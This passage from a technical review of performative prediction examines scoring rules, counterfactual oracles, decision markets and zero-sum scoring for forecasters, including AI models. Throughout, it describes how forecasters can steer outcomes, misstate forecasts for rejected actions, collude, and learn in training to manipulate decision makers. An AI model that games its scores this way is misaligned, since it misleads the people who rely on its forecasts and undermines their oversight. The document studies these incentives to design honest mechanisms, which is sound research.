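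The logarithmic score rules out publishing 0, because the event would still happen 20% of the time, and the penalty would then be infinite. The forecaster's best choice is a published forecast of about 0.18, which makes the probability of the event about 0.27.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of solution. A *performatively optimal* forecast, here 0, has the lowest expected penalty once its influence is counted. A *performatively stable* forecast, here 1/3, is the best response to the outcomes it produces. The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. If publishing 0.5 leaves the probability a distance μ from 50%, and the forecast has influence ε, then the stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε) from 50% and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε) away. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, those distances are 0.167 and 0.5.

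Steering can also destroy information. Let f(q) = b + 0.4q, where b varies between events from 0 to 0.6 and only the forecaster knows it. Under the Brier score, the best forecast is 5b − 1 when that lies between 0 and 1, so the forecaster publishes 0 whenever b is at most 0.2 and 1 whenever b is at least 0.4. A decision maker who understands the incentive can recover b only in the middle third of its range. If the coefficient on q is 0.1 instead of 0.4, b can range from 0 to 0.9, and the forecaster publishes a different forecast for each value of b between 0.05 and 0.85.

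### Adding a correction

Now suppose a decision maker corrects the raw report r to g(r) = 0.25 + 0.5r and publishes the result. The public responds to the corrected forecast, so the event's probability becomes

0.2 + 0.4(0.25 + 0.5r) = 0.3 + 0.2r.

| Raw report | Published forecast | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.375 |

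A forecaster who doesn't know about the correction might report 1/3, which would have been accurate if the decision maker had published it unchanged. The correction raises it to 0.417, and once the public responds to the corrected forecast, both numbers are wrong.

A forecaster who knows about the correction can honestly report 0.375, which matches the resulting probability, but the public sees 0.4375. To make the published forecast accurate, the forecaster has to report 0.167, which isn't what it believes. No report makes both the report and the published forecast accurate, because the correction changes every report except 0.5, and publishing 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.4. The forecaster needs to know both g and f to make either one accurate.

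Scoring also gives the forecaster an incentive to steer the outcome. If the Brier score applies to the published forecast, the forecaster wants that number to be as low as possible, so it reports 0. The decision maker then publishes 0.25, and the resulting probability is 0.30. If the score applies to the raw report, the best report is 1/3, which is only 0.033 below the resulting probability. This correction halves the raw report's influence on the probability, from 0.4 to 0.2, so the forecaster gains less by steering.

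### How inaccurate can the best forecast be?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, because only then does it match what the forecaster believes after publishing it. They prove that no strictly proper score always makes a fixed point the best forecast. If the response f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

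For a yes-or-no event, a short formula shows what the error depends on. Let G(q) be the expected score of an accurate forecast of q, with higher scores better. At the best published forecast between 0 and 1,

q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q).

The slope f′ measures the forecast's influence. G′ measures how much the forecaster gains from moving the probability, and G″ is the score's weight on accuracy. For the Brier score, G′/G″ is q − 1/2, so the error is the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%.

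If the influence never exceeds L, the error under the Brier score is therefore at most L/2. When L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best forecast is at most L/(2(1 − L)) away from it. The worked example reaches both limits, with an error of 0.2 and a distance of 1/3.

They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear responses and the Brier score. The average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. A quarter of the forecasts were off by more than 0.138. The responses were artificial, so these figures don't show how large the errors would be in practice.

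For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can make the error as small as they like by using a different score. If G′(q) = e^(Kq), the ratio G′/G″ in the formula is 1/K everywhere, so a large K makes every error small. In the worked example, K = 40 leads the forecaster to publish 0.35, and the resulting probability is 0.34.

This score is hard to use because the weight on accuracy also grows as e^(Kq). With K = 40, a small error near 2/3 is penalized nearly 800 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the weight on accuracy varies exponentially in every score with such a guarantee. They warn that an AI model trained with one of these scores might be much worse at predicting probabilities near 1/2 than near 2/3.

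With three or more outcomes, no score can provide the guarantee, even an impractical one. The weight on accuracy would have to be large in every direction at once, relative to the gain from steering, and no convex function G can achieve this across the whole range of forecasts. When the possible influence is small, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence.

### Several accurate forecasts

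A response can have more than one fixed point, and these can differ greatly in their consequences. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be accurate.

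The best forecast under the Brier score is 1, which is not one of these. Publishing 1 raises the probability of a run to 0.946, for an expected penalty of 0.054, while publishing 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.09. A forecaster who cares only about their score would therefore announce that a bank run is certain, even though a forecast of 0.1 would have been accurate and left the bank much safer.

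An exponential score would bring the forecast close to a fixed point, but the forecaster would still prefer some fixed points to others. The forecaster would prefer the highest under the version above and the lowest under its mirror image, where G′(q) = −e^(−Kq). The mirror image suits this bank, but the designer must know in advance which direction is harmful.

### Treating the response as given

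The incentive to steer disappears if the forecaster treats the event's probability as fixed while choosing its forecast. A forecast q* is performatively stable if it is the best forecast when the probability is held at f(q*). If the score is strictly proper, the best forecast equals that probability, so q* = f(q*) and q* is a fixed point of f.

Repeated retraining can find a stable point, which is a forecast that best fits the outcomes it produces. A developer publishes a forecast, observes the outcomes, fits the next forecast to them and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique stable point if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the outcomes aren't too sensitive to the forecast.

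Refitting a correction is a kind of retraining. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example keeps reporting 0.375 and the analyst changes the published number to match the latest observed frequency:

| Round | Published forecast | Observed frequency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4375 | 0.375 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.350 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.340 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.340 | 0.336 | 0.004 |

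Each round multiplies the error by 0.4, the forecast's influence. In the traffic example, the influence has size 1 and the error never shrinks.

When there are several fixed points, the first forecast determines which one retraining reaches. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.55 eventually leads to 0.1, and one of 0.65 leads to 0.9. A correction that added 0.1 to the first forecast could therefore turn a fairly safe bank into one that will probably fail, and the published forecasts would end up accurate with or without the correction.

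Oesterheld and colleagues find that some other procedures also reach fixed points or come close to them, including prediction markets in which each trader has little weight. They see an advantage in procedures that don't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. Whether training produces AI forecasters that take the response as given is a separate empirical question.

### Paying for honesty through audits

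*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to the score. The forecaster expects a larger penalty the further its forecast is from p, the probability before any forecast. In one model, publishing a forecast q moves the probability a fraction α of the way from p to q. Chan proves that, however large the audit penalty, no strictly proper score makes p the best forecast unless p is 0.5. With α = 0.2 and p = 0.7, the best forecast under the Brier score is about 0.77 without an audit and 0.725 with an expected audit penalty of (q − p)².

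Honesty becomes optimal if the forecaster receives a fixed payment instead of the score, because the audit is then its only reason to choose one number over another. But the auditor needs some way to know p, and Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

The target can also be wrong. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts push the probability towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. If p is 0.9, the audit rewards a forecast of 0.9, but publishing that forecast reduces the probability to 0.644.

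### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Another approach is to stop the scored forecast from influencing anyone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies *oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. In the paper's *counterfactual oracle* design, an event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores the answer once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

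An oracle that can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer has no reason to use that answer to steer people. Under a proper scoring rule, it does best by reporting the probability of the event given that nobody reads the answer.

The disadvantage is that the answers people do read can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for those people read. If a company would have earned 6, a prediction of 6 is correct when nobody reads it, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A published prediction for that company would be correct only at the fixed point, 10.5.

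A decision maker who knows how people respond can correct for this. Suppose the event in the worked example has a probability of 0.2 if nobody sees a forecast. The oracle answers 0.2, but publishing that number would raise the probability to 0.28. If the decision maker instead divides the answer by 0.6 and publishes 1/3, the published forecast is accurate. The oracle has no incentive to anticipate this correction, as long as the automatic system scores its raw answer.

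For some purposes, a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is more useful than an accurate public forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want warnings that prove false because someone acts on them. It also proposes an oracle whose answers are erased only in its planning model, so users wouldn't lose any real answers.

In the original design, the automatic scoring must be safe from manipulation and able to measure the question's outcome. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone still tests the treatment after an erasure. The users also cannot put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict that they will read the second one's answer. The first oracle's answer would then describe a world that a forecast has influenced. Feedback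 is also scarce, since an erasure rate of 1% yields only 100 scored answers from 10,000 questions.

### Forecasting each possible response separately

Boeken and colleagues ask the forecaster for a separate probability under each decision. In the Covid example, no single probability is accurate, but the forecaster can correctly say that many cases will occur without social distancing and few will occur with it. The forecast affects the outcome only through the distancing decision, so it does not change the probabilities stated for each decision. Boeken and colleagues call this property *forecast-invariance*.

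The condition must block every route from forecast to outcome. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home voluntarily, the probability of many cases without official distancing still depends on the forecast, so the forecaster would have to condition on voluntary behaviour too. Boeken and colleagues prove that if only the causal diagram is known, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditions block all such routes. They acknowledge that assuming all routes are blocked may be hard to justify in practice, and their theory covers only conditions with discrete values.

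When forecast-invariance holds, retraining is much simpler. If every condition can still occur whatever the forecast, and the model is flexible enough to represent the truth, a single refit gives a correct and stable forecast.

Ordinary proper scores can still reward misreporting, however. The forecast may influence which condition occurs, and the forecaster gains if that condition makes the outcome easier to predict. (The problem is most serious when the forecasts choose the action.)

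### Removing the reward for easier events

Steering the outcome can lower a forecaster's Brier penalty because the penalty includes the event's difficulty as well as the forecast's error. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose scoring only the error, which they call the *divergence*. In the worked example, a forecast of 0 has a divergence of 0.04 and the fixed point has a divergence of 0, so the fixed point scores best.

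The scorer can't observe the divergence directly because it depends on the true probability. But it can estimate the divergence without bias from several outcomes under the same forecast. With n outcomes, of which a share m are positive, the estimate is

(m − q)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

With two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, this simplifies to (q − y₁)(q − y₂). If the outcomes are independent and each equals 1 with probability f(q), the expected value is (q − f(q))², with no term for difficulty. A single estimate can be very noisy and even negative, but the noise doesn't change which forecast has the lowest expected penalty.

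This requires at least two outcomes for each condition under the same forecast, which is possible when a forecaster gives one number for many similar patients but not when predicting a single election. The outcomes must also be independent. If two towns receive the same forecast and their outcomes always match, the product is just the Brier penalty, and publishing 0 is again the best choice.

Divergence scoring also requires that a correct forecast exist, and it doesn't favour a good fixed point over a bad one. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all have an expected penalty of zero. For conditional forecasts, divergence scoring tests only the conditions that occur.

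If a decision maker corrects the report before publishing it, the scorer must also choose the right number to score, either the raw report or the published forecast. Suppose the correction is g(r) = 0.25 + 0.5r. If the scorer uses the divergence of the raw report, the forecaster reports 0.375 and the public sees 0.4375, which is inaccurate. If the scorer uses the divergence of the published forecast, the forecaster reports 0.167 and the public sees 1/3, which is accurate.

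## Can a forecaster be honest when its forecasts choose the action?

As in the Covid example, asking for a separate forecast under each possible action can stop forecasts from changing the probabilities they describe. But the forecasts still determine which action the decision maker takes, and only that action produces an outcome to score. A forecaster can therefore misstate its forecast for one action without penalty to steer the decision maker towards another.

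### Steering towards the more predictable action

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010, with an example that *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) takes as a starting point. One action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The decision maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast, and the forecaster receives a logarithmic penalty on its forecast for that action.

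| Reports for the two actions | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.25 | First | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | Second | 0.25 | 0.562 |

If the forecaster understates the first action's chance of success, the decision maker takes the second action and is half as likely to succeed, but the forecaster's expected score improves because the second action's outcome is more predictable. The same happens under the Brier score, where the expected penalty is 0.25 for the first action and 0.19 for the second.

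The forecaster prefers the second action whenever its belief about the first is between 0.25 and 0.75, and it can pool all those beliefs by reporting 0.20. Recalibration doesn't help, because the false forecast is never tested against an outcome, so the record contains only forecasts of 0.25 for actions that succeed 25% of the time.

In Hudson's medical example, some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Whether they die is easier to predict without the care, so the forecaster does best by claiming that care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care.

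Competition in a market creates a similar temptation. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which take forecasts for every action and cancel all bets on the actions not taken. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is 1/3. The market pays for improving on the previous forecast, so an honest report earns nothing, because the company then chooses wind, whose forecast the report didn't change. If the forecaster claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

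### What Othman and Sandholm proved

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is *quasi-strictly proper* when a single forecaster advises a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. A quasi-strictly proper rule leads the decision maker to the best action, makes honesty about that action strictly optimal, and gives the forecaster no reason to lie about the others. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the decision maker doesn't have to factor how good each outcome is into the score.

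When there are two possible outcomes, a symmetric, strictly proper score gives an honest forecaster the same expected score for a belief of 0.25 as for 0.75, and the lowest expected score for a belief of 0.5. A forecaster who can choose between an action with a 0.5 probability of success and one with a 0.25 probability will therefore always prefer the second, even though it is less likely to succeed.

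A separate, broader result is that if the decision maker never randomises, no score can make honesty about every action strictly optimal, because nothing tests the forecasts for rejected actions. The three main ways around these results are to randomise, give up symmetry, or use more than one forecaster.

### Giving every action some chance

Chen and colleagues have the decision maker take every action with positive probability and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. If action a has probability φ(a), the forecast for a is scored with probability φ(a), and its score is multiplied by 1/φ(a). The two factors cancel, so the forecaster's expected score is the same as if the decision maker had tested every action.

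Suppose the decision maker takes the action with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time, and divides the forecaster's Brier penalty by the probability of the action taken. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest forecaster then has an expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, whichever action is more likely to be taken. Reporting 0.20 instead of 0.50 for the first action raises the expected penalty by 0.3² = 0.09, and the forecaster gains nothing from changing which action is favored.

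Chen and colleagues compare the method to marking one randomly chosen question on each exam. If the examiner divides the mark by the probability of choosing that question, students have no reason to neglect questions that are unlikely to be chosen.

The randomisation does the decision maker little harm on average here, since taking the worse action 1% of the time lowers the chance of success by 0.0025. But the payments vary enormously. If the decision maker takes the second action and it succeeds, the forecaster's penalty is 0.75² × 100, or about 56. The decision maker must also be willing to take an action that everyone expects to be disastrous. Hudson doubts that people can commit to this, or that they know their own probabilities precisely enough to calculate the weights. For AI training, very small probabilities also require very large amounts of data.

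Chen and colleagues prove that a market can make honesty about every action strictly optimal only if every action, including those forecast to turn out worse, has a positive chance of being taken. Exceptions exist with a single forecaster, but they are too rare to be useful.

### Paying the forecaster from the results

The decision maker can instead give the forecaster a share of the gains. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a forecaster who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The decision maker follows the recommendation and pays the forecaster based on the prediction and the actual outcome.

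In one simple version, the forecaster reports the expected value m of its recommended action. If the action turns out to be worth y, it receives

my − m²/2.

This amounts to buying m shares in the project at a price that rises from 0 to m. The forecaster buys until the price reaches μ, the value it expects a share to have, so the number of shares it buys reveals μ. Its expected payment is then μ²/2, which rises with μ as long as values are positive, so it also wants to recommend the best action. If success is worth 1, the forecaster in Othman and Sandholm's example earns 0.125 on average by recommending the first action and 0.031 by recommending the second.

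Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment of this kind can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation and the recommended action's expected value. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of being worth 0, a 60% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. A forecaster could instead report chances of 40%, 20% and 40% and expect the same payment, because the mean is still 5. Rewarding accuracy about the spread would make the forecaster prefer predictable actions again.

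The decision maker must also be able to measure how good the result is. They only have to rate the outcome that occurs, so they don't need to write down their values in advance. But Hudson points out that an outcome might change those values, or the decision maker's ability to report them. When there are several forecasters, no forecaster may hold a position that pays off when the project fails, and some will earn money for information that doesn't affect the decision.

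Boeken and colleagues show how to get more information from the forecaster when any two actions differ in value by more than a known gap Δ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the decision maker can pay the forecaster the realised value plus Δ times an accuracy score between 0 and 1. The accuracy term is too small to change which action the forecaster prefers, but it makes an honest forecast for that action strictly optimal.

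A forecaster can prefer the worse action when two actions have similar expected payoffs. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and the decision maker chooses between a 50% chance of winning 1 and a certain payoff of 0.46. The gamble is better for the decision maker, but the forecaster's expected payment is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 for the gamble and 0.46 + 0.2 = 0.66 for the certain payoff, so it prefers the certain payoff.

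### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps a symmetric score and lets the decision maker always take the best action, but uses at least two forecasters. Let s be a strictly proper score, with higher values better, and let rᵢ be forecaster i's report for the action taken. With n forecasters, forecaster i receives

s(rᵢ, y) − (sum of s(rⱼ, y) over the other forecasters)/(n − 1).

These scores always add up to zero. For each action, the decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast, then takes the action with the best of these forecasts.

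Hudson assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. An honest forecaster then does at least as well on average as its rivals, whatever action the decision maker takes, so any forecaster can guarantee an expected score of at least zero by being honest. Because the scores sum to zero, every forecaster's expected score in equilibrium is exactly zero. The rest of the proof shows that any lie affecting the decision would let some forecaster raise its expected score.

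1. Suppose someone makes an action look better than the best action really is, and the decision maker takes it. Another forecaster can report honestly about that action without changing the decision, because only the most favourable forecast counts. It then beats the exaggerator and expects a positive score.
2. Suppose someone understates the best action. Another forecaster can report it honestly, which leads the decision maker to take it, and again expects a positive score.

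In every equilibrium, the decision maker therefore takes the best action and all forecasters report honestly on it. In the example, suppose both forecasters report 0.20 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. The decision maker takes the second action and both score zero. If one forecaster changes its first report to the honest 0.50, the decision maker switches to the first action, and under the Brier score the honest forecaster gains 0.09 and its rival loses 0.09. The event is harder to predict under the first action, but this affects both scores equally and cancels, so neither forecaster gains by lying to avoid it.

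Competition between forecasters only weakly discourages false forecasts for rejected actions. If one forecaster gives the second action far too low a probability, its rival may gain by overstating that probability just enough to get the action taken. Under the logarithmic score, the rival can gain this way against any report below about 0.08. Under the Brier score, the rival may be unable to gain even against a report of 0, because it would have to report at least 0.50 and would then have the larger error.

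The decision maker can get honest forecasts for more actions by randomising and, unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, can leave out any action they would never want to take. Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can achieve the main result only if it has this zero-sum form, apart from an extra term that depends on the other forecasters' reports.

### Different knowledge and collusion

If forecasters don't all know the same things, one can gain by misreporting. Suppose one forecaster correctly believes that action A has a 0.6 chance of success and action B a 0.5 chance, while its rival agrees about A but thinks B has a 0.2 chance. If both report honestly, the decision maker takes A and both score zero. If the first forecaster raises its report for B to 0.61, the decision maker takes B. The first forecaster's squared error is then 0.012 and its rival's is 0.09, so the first expects to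 gain 0.078. As in the energy market, a forecaster wants the decision maker to take the action that its rival is wrong about.

Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasters are copies of one AI model, since copies have the same information. Copies might find it easier to collude, but their combined score is always zero, so colluding can't raise it. This protection works only if they care about nothing but their scores. If both want the second action for some other reason, they can both understate how good the first would be without losing any score.

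Averaging the forecasts for each action causes a different problem. Hudson proves that averaging works with two forecasters, if the decision maker maximises expected utility, but not always with more. Suppose an action has a 0.5 chance of success, but ten forecasters all report 0 for it and 0.25 for the other action. One forecaster acting alone can raise the first average only to 0.10 and lower the second only to 0.225. The second stays higher, so no forecaster can profit by being honest alone. Several acting together could, so here the ability to form coalitions helps the decision maker.

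In the first version of the paper, Hudson (2024) proposed occasionally leaving one forecaster out of the average. That wouldn't help in this example, because the other nine forecasts would still favour the worse action. The 2025 version omits this proposal but keeps a simpler alternative for any number of forecasters, which is picking one at random and taking the action that looks best according to that forecaster's report.

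### Training models to compete

Hudson tested the mechanism in a small simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker was more likely to choose actions that looked better. During training, Hudson let the forecasting model learn directly from how its forecasts changed the decision, so it had every opportunity to learn to steer that decision.

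A model trained on its own score steered the decision maker's choice of action. Its accuracy on the actions taken rose the most, but its accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply after an early improvement, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. The same happened when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the model to produce two competing forecasts that disagreed, so small differences in knowledge did not cause steering to return.

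In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer decisions with their forecasts. Zero-sum training with two differing forecasts removed this behavior faster and more completely than training in which the forecasts no longer affected the decision. The results held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or sampled more than two forecasters. The simulation shows that the mechanism can counter a strong incentive to steer, but not how often ordinary training produces that incentive.

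### Choosing which outcomes to report

All these mechanisms assume that the decision maker has listed the outcomes in advance. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) lets the forecasters choose which outcomes to distinguish. In the paper's example, a company is deciding whether to replace its software.

| Outcome | Value | Probability with old software | Probability with new software |
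|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Meets target | 9 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Minor failure | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Major failure | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The old software has the higher expected value, 7.60 compared with 7.45. Suppose the company splits the probability of any merged group evenly among the outcomes in it. Merging the two good outcomes doesn't change the decision. If a forecaster also merges the two failures, the new software appears better, at 7.75 compared with 7.40, because the company can no longer see that the new software's failures are mostly major. Every probability in the merged forecast is true, so an ordinary score would not count it as an error.

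Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably get a single forecaster to report the simplest sufficient list. The simplest possible list is sometimes sufficient, so it must earn the top score in those cases. But a forecaster can then also report that list to hide something important.

Their solution uses two forecasters. The first proposes a list of categories, and the second may split them further. If S₁ and S₂ measure the simplicity of the two lists on a scale from 0 to 1, the first forecaster receives 2S₁ − S₂ and the second receives the negative of that. If the split changes the decision, the first also loses 4 points and the second gains 4. Suppose the first list has simplicity 0.8 and the second forecaster's split reduces it to 0.6. The second forecaster's score falls from −0.8 to −1.0 if the decision stays the same, but rises to 3.0 if the decision changes. In equilibrium,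 the first forecaster gives the simplest list for which no further split would change the decision, and the second repeats it. A version that adds Hudson's zero-sum score also produces honest forecasts for the action taken, again assuming shared beliefs.

One experiment tested the second opinion by training a model to reveal as few pixels as possible of a handwritten digit to a judge. The model learned to show 34.9 of the 784 pixels on average, and the judge still identified over 98.5% of digits correctly. In another, Claude Opus 5 wrote software tests to help a weaker model judge which of two programs to choose. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests. Strongly worded requests for simplicity cut the number to just under 2, but the judge's choices got worse. Prompts that described the mechanism gave better combinations of brevity and accuracy than the ordinary prompts. When eight open models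 were trained with these rewards, six learned to use fewer tests, and only one became significantly less useful to the judge.

### Correcting the forecasts before choosing

None of these papers works out what happens if the decision maker corrects the conditional forecasts before choosing. If the scorer still uses the raw reports, the answers follow from the papers' proofs.

If success is worth the same under every action, applying one increasing correction to all the forecasts, such as the √3 formula, leaves their order unchanged, so the decision maker takes the same action and the incentives stay the same. If success is worth more under some actions than others, the correction can change which action looks best. A 0.3 chance of winning 1 is worth more than a 0.6 chance of winning 0.48, but the √3 formula turns these chances into 0.19 and 0.67, which makes the second look better.

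Corrections that differ between actions can also change the order. Suppose forecasters believe that two actions have success probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45. The decision maker thinks forecasts for the first action run too high and subtracts 0.10 from them, so honest reports become 0.40 and 0.45. The three mechanisms then give different results:

| Mechanism | Reports | Action favoured |
|---|---|---|
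| Randomising with weighted scores | 0.50 and 0.45 | Second |
| Paying from the results | 0.50 and less than 0.40 | First |
| Zero-sum scores | Honest about the action taken | Second |

Under Chen and colleagues' method, a forecaster still has an incentive to be honest about every action after any correction that leaves each action some chance of being chosen. They note that the decision maker can set the probabilities after seeing the forecasts, and a correction is one way to do that. But the scorer must calculate the weights from the final probabilities. Suppose the decision maker takes the favoured action 90% of the time, but the scorer calculates the weights as if there had been no correction. An honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is then 2.26, and the forecaster can cut this to 0.50 by reporting 0.39 for the second action.

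A forecaster paid from the results has a reason to undo the correction. Suppose it states a value for each action instead of recommending one, and receives my − m²/2, where m is the value it stated for the action taken and y is the result. If it reports both values honestly, the decision maker takes the second action and the expected payment is 0.101. If it reports the first honestly but gives 0.39 for the second, the decision maker takes the first action and the expected payment is 0.125. The false forecast is never tested because the second action isn't taken.

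Under Hudson's mechanism, honesty remains an equilibrium no matter how the decision maker corrects the forecasts. A forecaster facing honest rivals can't expect a positive score under any action, so it has nothing to gain by changing the decision. If the decision maker corrects each forecast separately and then uses the most favourable one for each action, the rest of the proof also holds, with "best after correction" in place of "best". The decision maker takes the second action, and every forecaster is honest about it.

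Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the correction is right. If the first action succeeds 50% of the time, the forecaster paid from the results prevents a mistake that would lower the probability of success by 0.05. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, that forecaster defeats a useful correction and lowers the probability of success by the same amount, while the zero-sum forecasters leave the correction in place.

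Rejected actions, like overridden proposals, produce no outcomes that an analyst could use to fit a correction. Without randomisation, the analyst has to assume that forecasts for rejected actions have the same errors as forecasts for chosen actions, even though forecasters have much less reason to be careful with forecasts for rejected actions. The randomisation that keeps forecasters honest also supplies the missing data. If a decision maker randomly takes the less favoured of two actions 10% of the time, every 1,000 decisions produce about 100 outcomes for less favoured actions.

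## Do trained AI systems learn to compensate for corrections?

Training should favour whichever report is best under the reward, but a trained system may never learn to give it. Whether it does depends on which number the developer scores, which number the learning method records as the system's own action, and how many rounds of results the developer compares at once. Four set-ups cover most of the possibilities.

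| What earns the reward | Does training favour pre-distortion? |
|---|---|
| The raw output | No |
| The output of a fixed correction | Yes, towards the inverse of the correction |
| The final decision, after a person has responded | Yes, if people give the report too little or too much weight |
| The output of a correction that an analyst refits between rounds | It favours whatever distortion the latest map undoes, and sometimes reports that lead to a better next map |

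In all four, trial and error can shape the reports without the system representing the correction at all.

### Loss on the raw output

A correction made after a forecast is scored can't affect any training update, so training doesn't reward the model for distorting its forecasts to offset the correction. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasters this way. They used questions that had already resolved, so the forecasts couldn't influence the outcomes either.

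Details of the training method can still act as unintended corrections. The usual version of the method Turtel and colleagues used subtracts the average score of the answers sampled for the same question from each answer's score, then divides the result by the spread of those scores. They left out the division to preserve the scoring rule's incentives, and a short calculation shows how it can change them.

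Suppose the evidence supports 0.7 and the sampled answers are all close to that. Under the Brier score, a slightly higher report gains a little if the event happens and loses more than twice as much if it doesn't, and the two effects cancel over many questions. Dividing by the spread of the scores makes the gain and loss equal in size. Because the event happens 70% of the time, training then pushes the report up until it reaches 1. The same happens for every belief above 0.5, so training pools these beliefs into a single report of 1 even though the score is strictly proper.

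Turtel and colleagues also omitted a common penalty for moving away from the untrained model, which would have pulled reports towards that model's answers. They did keep one small correction, clipping forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring, so a model gains nothing by distinguishing 0.9995 from 0.9999.

Even with these precautions, their five scores produced different forecasters. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.165, and ranked events best. The one trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated, and its forecasts contained the least random noise. The worst calibrated model was trained on a score that concentrates its weight near 50%. Its calibration error was 0.095, not much better than the untrained model's 0.110. That score penalizes a small error near 10% about 1,300 times less than the same error near 50%. Only 28.5% of the test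 events happened, so many good forecasts were low, where the score penalizes small errors very little.

Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds. Small differences in overall accuracy changed from run to run, but the two models continued to differ in their mix of information and noise. A raw report can therefore differ from what the evidence supports for reasons unrelated to an expected correction.

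### Loss after a fixed correction

If the developer applies the √3 formula before scoring, the best report is the number that the formula turns into the model's belief. Training can move a model towards that report one comparison at a time. Suppose the evidence supports 0.70 and the model samples two answers, 0.62 and 0.70, which the formula turns into 0.70 and 0.81.

- If the event happens, the answer of 0.70 has the lower Brier penalty, by 0.055.
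- If it doesn't happen, the answer of 0.62 has the lower penalty, by 0.170.

The answer of 0.70 wins more often, but 0.62 is ahead by 0.0127 on average, so repeated updates favour it.

The advantage is small compared with the random variation in individual outcomes. The average difference would exceed two standard errors only after about 260 questions like this one. The runs by Turtel and colleagues used 6,400 questions (200 batches of 32), which should be enough to reveal an advantage of this size in the middle of the scale.

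The training signal is much weaker near certainty. At a belief of 0.99, reporting honestly worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001, so a model might learn to shade its reports at a belief of 0.70 but never at 0.99. An analyst who assumed full compensation would then misread the model's most confident reports.

### Learning methods that ignore a correction

The example above assumes that training credits the reward to the number the model stated, but some methods credit it to the corrected number. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The paper extends the standard description of states, actions and rewards with a rule that determines which action the environment executes, given the agent's *policy*, or way of choosing actions. The rule can represent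 a safety constraint, a human override or a faulty motor.

| Learning objective | Example | Adapts to changes in its current action? | Adapts to changes in its later actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total reward directly | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value of the policy, using the next action the agent would choose | "Virtual" Sarsa | No | No |
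| Value of the policy, using the next action executed | "Empirical" Sarsa | No | Yes |

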